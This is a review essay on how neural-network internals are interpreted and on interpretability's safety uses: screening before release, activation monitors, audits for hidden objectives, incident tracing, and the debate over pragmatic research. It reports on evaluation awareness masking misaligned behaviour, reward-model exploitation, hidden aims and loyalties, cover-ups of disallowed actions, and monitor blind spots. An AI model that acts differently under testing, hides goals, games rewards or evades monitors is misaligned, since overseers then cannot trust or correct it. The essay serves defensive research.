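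Resistance to noise in the weights rules out such arbitrary representations, but good performance on new data and resistance to noise in the inputs don't. For example, a two-layer linear network with one weight per layer outputs its input *x* whether its weights are (10, 0.1) or (1, 1). If the second weight rises by 0.1, the output becomes 2*x* in the first case and 1.1*x* in the second. Braun and colleagues proved that in the two-layer linear networks least sensitive to this noise, the training data fully determine how similar the representations of different inputs are. This may help explain why separately trained networks often develop similar representations.

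They also edited a ReLU network that classified handwritten digits so that its activations on 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants. The edit did not change the network's predicted labels for the training set. Producing the picture took deliberate optimisation, so the result shows what is possible rather than what ordinary training produces.

Better evidence comes from *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), which compares two networks that draw the same skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's entire input-output mapping. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by selecting the ones they liked. The other had the same architecture but started from random weights, and Kumar and colleagues trained it by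 gradient descent, the standard method, to copy the finished picture.

In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, the two halves seem to become symmetrical only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's internals a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network represents one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because pieces that should be independent affect one another. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network can widen the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas such changes in the copy distort the picture with no recognisable pattern.

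Kumar and colleagues also changed the weights in random directions, and the difference between the original and the copy remained. Because this test doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, it counts against the objection that the copy is just as orderly but in rotated coordinates, like a variable that no single neuron represents. However, the comparison covers only a few small networks, and the search that produced the Picbreeder skull differed from ordinary training in many ways.

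Their evidence that large language models have the same problem is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but when adding 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 instead of 9 each time. Separate mechanisms for stationery and poultry would explain this, but so would one unreliable mechanism. More recent intervention experiments found shared components for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B.

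### Clock and pizza

Networks that add numbers on a clock face raise the same problem for algorithms. The sine-and-cosine algorithm recovered from a modular addition network adds two angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named it the clock and described an alternative, the pizza, which averages the two points instead:

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b\\ \sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b\end{pmatrix} = \cos\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\\ \sin\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

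On a 12-hour clock, 8 and 7 are at 240° and 210°, so their midpoint is at 225°. The midpoint of 1 and 2 is at 45°, across the centre. Both pairs add up to 3 o'clock, and the midpoints of all pairs with that sum lie on the same line through the centre. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

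The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The formulas for the score of a candidate answer *c* show the same weakness:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{pizza: } \Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Here *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers. Both scores are highest when *c* is the right answer, except that the pizza score is 0 for every candidate when *a* and *b* are opposite each other. Networks make up for this by combining several dials on which the numbers have different neighbours.

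Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add numbers modulo 59. In a network with attention fixed to be uniform, they isolated single dials and found that the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. One dial gave the right answer for 32.8% of sums, and three gave it for 91.4%. A network with ordinary, learned attention got every sum right with three dials, and its scores depended much less on the difference between the two numbers being added. This contrast between the networks was visible in their output scores, but researchers who recorded only the final answers would have missed it.

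In 2025, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argued that both are versions of one abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. According to this theorem, several small remainders can determine a larger one. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13, it must be 10. A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, so the networks use an approximation. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to numbers that lie close together on its own dial, and combining a few dials makes one answer stand out. The paper compares the abstract algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can implement with either a queue or a linked list.

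Whether clock and pizza are the same therefore depends on the level of description:

| What to compare | Same or different? |
|---|---|
| Final answers | Same, given enough dials |
| Score of the right answer | Different: only the pizza's depends on *a* − *b* |
| How the two numbers combine | Different: the clock multiplies sines and cosines, and the pizza averages points |
| Abstract algorithm | Same: both narrow down the answer on several dials |

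The abstract description is better for explaining what many networks have in common, while the more detailed one is better for predicting how damage affects a network. When reduced to one dial, a pizza network fails on pairs of numbers opposite each other on the dial, but a clock network doesn't.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute whether trained networks use the clock at all. A clock network should place every pair of numbers on the edge of a circle, whereas averaging spreads them over a disc. They examined hundreds of networks and found the disc with both kinds of attention, even in a network that Zhong and colleagues had described as a clock. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

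If this also holds for the network that adds modulo 113, the explanation of that network needs a different middle step. The last step could stay largely the same, since both algorithms end by comparing the sine and cosine of the sum with those of each candidate.

### Counting the explanations of one network

We might expect different networks with the same outputs to have different explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether even a single network has only one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

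A search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They had an average of 535.8 consistent logic-gate interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. Searching in the other direction, from two candidate algorithms to neurons that matched their variables, gave 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

The numbers are large partly because the same activation can match several gates. Suppose a neuron outputs the sum of the two inputs, which is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count 1 and 2 as "on", and AND if we count only 2 as "on".

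As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers but didn't solve the problem.

The circuit counts are high partly because the test was lenient. A circuit passed if it gave the right outputs on its own, even if the full network also relied on other parts. A test of completeness would therefore exclude some of the 85. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because they passed the standard causal test. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would resolve the ambiguity, since one extra node is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

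Evidence of the same problem exists in language models, although listing every circuit in them is impossible. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs used to search for circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It found circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable, so it would be a mistake to treat them as separate specialised mechanisms. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in three families of language models. It was common for more than one subset to be enough to produce an answer when the model's confidence in the answer was low, and less common when its confidence was high.

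### When any algorithm fits any network

Causal abstraction requires a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm for a task fits almost any network that solves it. The theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
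- every layer's activations still distinguish all the inputs;
- every output is reachable from every layer;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If the activations still identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute the algorithm's variables from them, whether or not the network itself computes those variables. When an intervention changes the variables, the map can pair each new set of values with activations that make the remaining layers produce the algorithm's answer.

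Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. The task was to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, and the algorithm checks the order of the names. When the map was a flexible neural network, Pythia models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on held-out examples. These models couldn't do the task at all, so the experiment goes further than the theorem. Linear maps came close to 100% only on the fully trained model.

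An obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue that whether a network implements an algorithm always depends on which maps are allowed. They describe a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, for example whether the objects match in both pairs. No grouping of its neurons corresponded to the steps of the obvious algorithm, but a rotation of the activations revealed them. Like linear probes, linear maps also extract information that later layers can easily use.

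The drawback is that linear maps may miss variables that a network represents nonlinearly. Some small recurrent networks that repeat sequences use nonlinear representations. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained language model represented a causal variable nonlinearly, but Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for nonlinear representations strong. They see no principled way to decide how complex the maps should be, which is the dilemma their title refers to.

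Another proposed restriction is that the map must generalise. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. However, the maps for random language models worked on held-out examples, so a useful test needs inputs that differ more from the training examples. Researchers can also run the same search on a network with random weights, as they do for probes. The flexible maps would have failed this control, because they scored just as well on untrained models.

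### When the differences matter

If a question is only about a fixed model's outputs, the answer is the same for any network with the same input-output mapping. For example, a loan applicant who wants to know what income would have secured approval doesn't need to know which hidden units contributed to the refusal.

Two networks with the same input-output mapping can give different outputs after further training. Suppose we train the two ReLU networks to output 4 at *x* = 1, where both now output 3. After one step of gradient descent on the loss ½(*f* − 4)² with a step size of 0.1, network A outputs 3.73 and network B outputs 3.81. The outputs differ because the size of each weight change depends on the other weights. Kumar and colleagues expect fractured representations to make later learning harder for a similar reason. If a network has separate mechanisms for arithmetic in calculus and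 in physics, improving one won't improve the other. They have not shown this in large models.

Editing has the same effect, as removing a hidden unit from A and B showed. Deleting a capability or correcting a fact requires knowing which components the model relies on, including any backups.

Networks A and B agree on every possible input, so testing them on new inputs can't tell them apart. But when researchers have compared explanations only on a limited set of tests, new inputs can distinguish them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that such explanations can diverge arbitrarily on unseen data.

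The choice between explanations can also matter outside research, such as when someone files a circuit as regulatory evidence. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven decisions that analysts make and concluded that such evidence isn't robust to reasonable changes in them.

### One true algorithm or several useful ones?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* associates much mechanistic research with scientific realism, the view that a network has one true explanatory algorithm for researchers to discover. On this view, the thousands of explanations for the XOR network show that current tests are too weak. Better tests would require an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out and to agree with several independent kinds of evidence.

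Méloux and colleagues prefer a pragmatic view, on which explanations are models, judged by how well they support prediction and control. Several explanations can then be acceptable at once. They compare this with classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate with either Lagrangians or Hamiltonians. The two formulations describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results.

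Pragmatism has an advantage when a simple explanation is slightly inexact. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that compares pairs of objects correctly except for one pair that it wrongly treats as matching. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, but the simpler algorithm without it may be more useful because it lets us say that the network misrepresents the pair. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows for such cases by accepting an interpretation if its output stays within a chosen distance of the circuit's.

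The weakness of pragmatism is that people can judge an explanation's usefulness only by the uses they have tried. An explanation that predicts a model's answers well may be a poor guide to editing the model, and nobody may notice until an edit fails.

Both views are compatible with an intervention having a definite result. Removing the first hidden unit from network A leaves 2*x*, and any explanation that predicts otherwise is wrong. But there may be no single answer to which algorithm the network uses until someone specifies the level of description and which maps are allowed.

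Narrower claims are easier to settle. For example, the claim that two attention heads are enough to carry an answer can be true even if other pairs would also do. He et al. tested 223 claims about circuits in language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and established 220 of them with a guaranteed limit on the error rate. Each claim applies only to the model tested. When they compared two training runs that differed only in their random seed, the smallest sufficient set they found had one head in one model and five in the other, although both models were at least 97% accurate. Careful statistics also matter, because simple estimates from 100 prompts wrongly supported 38% of false claims that were close to the threshold.

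## Which target serves which safety purpose?

Safety decisions usually depend on a narrow claim about a model rather than a full account of it. For example, a company may need to know whether a model is ready for release, or why a released model attacked a server. The claim determines which target to explain and what evidence to collect.

| Purpose | Main target | Evidence needed | What the evidence can't support |
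|---|---|---|---|
| Screening before release | Input-output mapping | Tests on ordinary inputs and on inputs designed to cause failures | The model behaves well on other inputs, or when it doesn't suspect a test |
| Monitoring in use | Safety-relevant feature | Detection and false-alarm rates on realistic traffic, compared with simpler monitors | No alarm means no harm, or the feature caused the behaviour |
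| Finding a hidden aim | Latent space, then a safety-relevant feature | A proposed aim that correctly predicts new behaviour | The model has no other aims |
| Tracing an incident | Generating algorithm for that output | Interventions on replays of the incident, with controls | Other incidents had the same cause |
| Ruling something out | Generating algorithm, complete enough to cover every relevant input | A proof, or a search that would very probably have found the problem | Anything outside the proof's assumptions or the search's reach |

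### Screening before release

Developers screen a model by running it on many inputs and looking for harmful outputs, which doesn't require interpreting its internals. One confirmed failure proves that the model can fail in that way. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, especially if it can recognise tests.

Anthropic met this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but rose to about 8% when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes the vector as the difference in activations between a prompt about being in a test and one about talking to a real user.

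Here a safety-relevant feature helped correct a measurement of the input-output mapping. The 8% is good evidence that the 0% was misleading, but it doesn't estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in use, because the steered model differs from the released one and the vector may also represent general suspicion.

### Monitoring in use

A monitor has to flag bad behaviour while people are using the model, so it needs a reliable signal but not an explanation of the cause. If researchers already know what they want to detect and have labelled examples, simple probes are hard to outperform.

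Google DeepMind's team tested this by training probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, and published the results in March 2025. Some probes used the model's activations directly, and others used only a few sparse autoencoder features. The team tested both kinds on prompts like those in the training data and on unfamiliar ones, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. It had expected the autoencoder probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts because they were built from readable features.

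Instead, ordinary linear probes were almost perfect on both sets. Probes with about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and a probe with a single feature couldn't fit even the training data. The limit on the number of features was not the only problem. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations than on the activations themselves, so the autoencoder had discarded information that the probes needed. This is one detection task, but it is a fair test of the main reason for preferring the more complicated method.

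Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually perform worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but neurons need no training or labels. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions and their Jacobian lens readouts. This makes neurons useful when a new concern arises and nobody has collected examples yet. Once there are enough examples, a trained probe will probably do better.

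The simplest alternative to an internal monitor is to read the model's written reasoning. This often works well on complex tasks, where the model needs to write down intermediate steps, but changes in training can make the reasoning less informative. For example, a developer who rewards a model for harmless-looking reasoning may teach it to leave out the harmful parts.

Lindsey argues that the problem is growing, citing Claude Mythos 5.2's improved ability to reason without writing its steps down and OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The Claude result makes written reasoning that shows no sign of trouble less reassuring, but it doesn't show that the model conceals anything.

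An internal monitor helps to the extent that it catches harmful actions that reading the model's written reasoning misses. Suppose reading the reasoning catches 80 of 100 harmful actions. A probe that catches the same 80 adds nothing, but one that catches only 15, all among the other 20, raises the total to 95. The second probe would look useless if judged by its overall accuracy. Developers should therefore test internal monitors on cases where the written reasoning reveals nothing.

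### Finding a hidden aim

An auditor looking for a hidden aim doesn't know in advance what to look for, so methods that can suggest candidates are useful. Nanda says his team found sparse autoencoders "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model, even though they performed worse than linear probes and steering vectors when the concept was already known. An auditor can search the features an autoencoder finds without first choosing a concept to label, as training a probe requires.

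*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could find an aim that the researchers had planted in a language model. The researchers first taught the model about supposed errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited errors it had been taught about but not trained to exploit, so it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models rather than a fixed set of habits.

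Four teams then investigated the model for three days without knowing how it had been trained. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth could only send prompts to the model and read its replies, and didn't find the aim.

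The game's results are encouraging for auditors with full access, but they don't show how much examining the model's internals helped. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and the data included documents describing the errors the model would exploit. If a model developed an aim through ordinary training, its data might contain no such documents. Only one team had restricted access, so differences in skill or luck could also have affected the result.

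*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) compares tools more directly. Its 56 models have hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, which they don't reveal when asked. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. Tools for examining internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. The most effective ones used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation.

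Some tools produced useful evidence on their own but didn't make the agent more successful. An investigator has to decide when to use a tool, tell real clues from false ones and work out what to test next. A tool that adds many irrelevant clues can waste time even if the right one is among them. The benchmark therefore measures how well this agent used the tools, and a better investigator might get more from the same internal evidence.

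Shone and Dunlap's neurons helped auditors in a narrower setting, where the unwanted behaviour came from further training and the original model was available. They compared each neuron in the further-trained model with the same neuron in the original. Some models had backdoors, others had become broadly harmful after training on narrow harmful data, and others had picked up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. The further training mostly reused functions that neurons already had, so descriptions made for the original model can still be useful. However, the method doesn't work without the original model.

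A suggestive feature is only a starting point for an audit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists reverse inference among the errors neuroscientists had to confront. Reverse inference means inferring a mental state from activity in a brain region that also has other functions. Similarly, a "deception" feature might be active because a model intends to lie or because it is summarising a novel about a con artist. A better test is to assume the model has the suspected aim, predict something new from it, and check the prediction. If a model aims for high scores from reward models, telling it about a previously unknown error in reward models should change its answers.

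### Tracing the cause of an incident

After an incident, investigators know what the model did and want to know why. According to Lindsey, Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant effort into investigating such cases.

Nanda gives the example of a model that inserts a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. The model may have been confused, or it may have been trying to weaken the monitoring. The developer would respond very differently to these two explanations, and outsiders are unlikely to accept the more alarming one without a rigorous case for it.

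Investigators can start without looking inside the model, by replaying the recorded conversation many times, changing one part at a time, and checking whether the behaviour becomes less common. If removing an ambiguous instruction stops the model from inserting flaws, that instruction was part of the cause. This explains the incident at the level of the input-output mapping and may be enough to prevent a repeat.

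To find out how the instruction led to the flaw, investigators need to trace the steps inside the model and test them by intervention. Suppose the model inserts the flaw in 40 of 100 replays. If suppressing a feature for evading oversight lowers this to 5, while suppressing random features of the same strength leaves it near 40, the evasion feature probably contributes to the behaviour. Investigators could test the competing explanation, that the model misread the task, by suppressing a feature for misreading it.

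It is hard to choose the right feature because similar-looking features can have different effects, as Goel and colleagues found with features for "green" and for desperation. In an incident report, the fact that a feature for the relevant topic was active would therefore be weak evidence of the cause.

Even thorough testing establishes a cause only for the replays. The original run may have depended on details missing from the logs, and the model may behave differently if it detects that the replay is part of an investigation. The result also doesn't show that the same feature caused other incidents.

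### Ruling something out

Ruling out a hidden aim is harder than finding one, because failing to find something is evidence of its absence only if the search would probably have found it. Let *p* be the probability that a model has a harmful aim before an audit, and *d* the probability that the audit would find it if it exists. If the audit raises no false alarms and finds nothing, the probability becomes

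$$P(\text{aim}\mid\text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}$$

If *p* is 10%, an audit that finds 80% of such aims lowers the probability to about 2%, and one that finds 30% lowers it to about 7%. Auditors can estimate *d* from models with planted aims, but the estimate will be too high if naturally occurring aims are harder to find.

Unlearning methods train a model to forget particular material, such as dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models trained to forget material related to WMDP-cyber, a test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The unlearning that generalised seemed to work like a backdoor, in which certain inputs trigger a special behaviour. A low score on WMDP-cyber therefore doesn't establish that the knowledge is gone, and someone who finds a way round the trigger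 may be able to recover it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that people struggle both to rule out harmful behaviour and to find definitive evidence of large-scale risks because they don't understand models' internal mechanisms. Better interpretability could therefore help to settle whether those risks exist.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told Wiblin that he saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as seeing no realistic world in which researchers understand enough to give "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want". So far the evidence supports him. Proofs based on a network's mechanism cover only very small transformers, and the best attribution graphs leave much of a large model unexplained. Internal evidence is still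 worth using, because an audit that lowers a risk from 10% to 2% is valuable even without a guarantee.

### Judging an interpretability claim

Before relying on an explanation, people need to know what would show that it is wrong. Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability methods by the strength of their evidence as well as the understanding they offer. They cite recent calls for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and useful in evaluations or other applications.

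Their survey also distinguishes causal necessity from sufficiency. A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour stops without it, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour. For example, if a particular direction is necessary for a model to refuse requests, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests. If the direction is sufficient, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

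The same experimental result can be adequate for one purpose and inadequate for another, because purposes differ in whether they require necessity or sufficiency. A monitor requires neither, as long as its signal stays reliable. Steering a model towards refusal requires a direction that is sufficient to produce refusal. Deleting a capability by removing components requires those components to be necessary, with no backups that can take over.

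*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, which requires stating its uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives. It cites a neuroscience study in which research groups reached different results from the same data on the same question. After a serious AI incident, two teams could analyse the same logs independently. Disagreement about the cause would be a useful warning before anyone changes the model.

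Barez and colleagues also warn that interpretability carries risks. A partial or mistaken explanation can create false confidence, a method that worked in the laboratory can fail in use, and attackers can exploit what researchers learn. For example, if a model is openly available, someone who knows which direction makes it refuse requests can remove that direction. Research on internals also uses time and money that could go to other safety work.

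### The case for pragmatic research

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability should aim at these practical purposes directly or first try to understand networks fully. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had switched to the practical approach over the previous year. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with a real safety goal and then finding a proxy task, which is a problem researchers can study now to measure progress towards that goal. One such task is to stop a model from suspecting that it is being tested. The paper also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's reasoning, and developing more complicated ones only if those fail.

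The team's main reason is that researchers easily fool themselves. It spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately and with fewer active features. Perfect reconstruction seemed unrealistic, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable. The team learned much more once it asked whether autoencoders helped with particular tasks. The Sonnet 4.5 audit also supports this, because a simple steering vector worked there without any contribution from attempts at complete reverse engineering.

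The pragmatic approach still allows exploration. Nanda's team lets people follow their curiosity in a promising area, usually for about two weeks, and then looks for a task that can test whether they have found something true and useful.

One commenter on the essay objected that important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for their use. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted the effects of mechanics and evolutionary theory, or limited themselves to work that would pay off within ten years. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from incremental improvements, which can reduce risk substantially without solving alignment. The two positions are compatible for the field as a whole, but they conflict when a team has to choose its next project.

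*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more specifically that internal methods take extra work but compete on task scores with black-box methods that don't need it. The research that survives is then whatever scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. The essay's example is natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. These describe activations in text, but people can't trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may invent thoughts that the model didn't have.

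The pragmatic team has a partial answer, because it accepts a proxy task only if success would persuade researchers that they had moved closer to the real goal. If a task is badly chosen, researchers should choose a better one. But some kinds of understanding may help only with future models, and no current task can measure that benefit well.

### The case for ambitious research

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, defended full mechanistic understanding as a goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). He first argues that understanding the mechanism helps when different explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as they might if a model were scheming. He compares this with debugging a program. A programmer can add print statements and learn a little from each run, or use a debugger to inspect the program's state and discover several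 mistaken assumptions at once.

Gao's second argument concerns future systems, which may differ greatly from current ones. Researchers who know why a safety method works can check whether the conditions it depends on hold in a new model, but if they know only that it works, they have little basis for predicting when it will stop working. This is the best reason to continue ambitious research, since a probe's success on today's proxy task doesn't show when the probe will fail.

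Cammarata is optimistic about achieving this aim because researchers may be able to study neurons and circuits directly, using AI agents to run experiments at a much larger scale than people could. He calls his retrained version of InceptionV1 the first non-trivial network that he feels he mostly understands. That is real progress, but mostly understanding an image classifier is far from fully explaining a language model that can conceal a goal.

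Google DeepMind's team accepts that ambitious research might succeed with more time and doesn't ask everyone to stop doing it, but argues that more researchers should take the pragmatic approach. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* partly agrees with both positions and proposes a third approach, in which researchers train systems to explain a model's activations and judge those systems by how well they predict the model's behaviour.

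Other critics think interpretability received too much attention from the start. One commenter on the pragmatic essay had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open problems in machine learning safety and considered the retreat from full reverse engineering foreseeable. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts replies to the broader charge that the field has produced little of use. His examples include the discovery of attention heads that continue repeated patterns, which led to better designs for a different type of language model, and an attribution method that helped researchers build a leading image classifier in 2013. These examples are evidence that interpretability is useful, but most of them improved models' performance rather than their safety.

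### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, long associated with the ambitious approach, announced on 3 December 2026 that it had moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says the team changed direction because developers need to catch misbehaviour during training and use, explain incidents to the public, and predict how training will affect a model's alignment. As models' written reasoning becomes less valuable, it becomes more urgent to develop and test monitors that read activations.

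The team now also studies models at several levels of abstraction instead of concentrating on breaking them into their smallest readable parts. This suits the questions investigators ask. For example, an investigator who wants to know whether a model believed it had permission to attack a server may need a tested account of that belief and its effects, but not of every neuron involved. The team also continues basic research on how models think and how their training generalises, so its programme is not purely task-driven.
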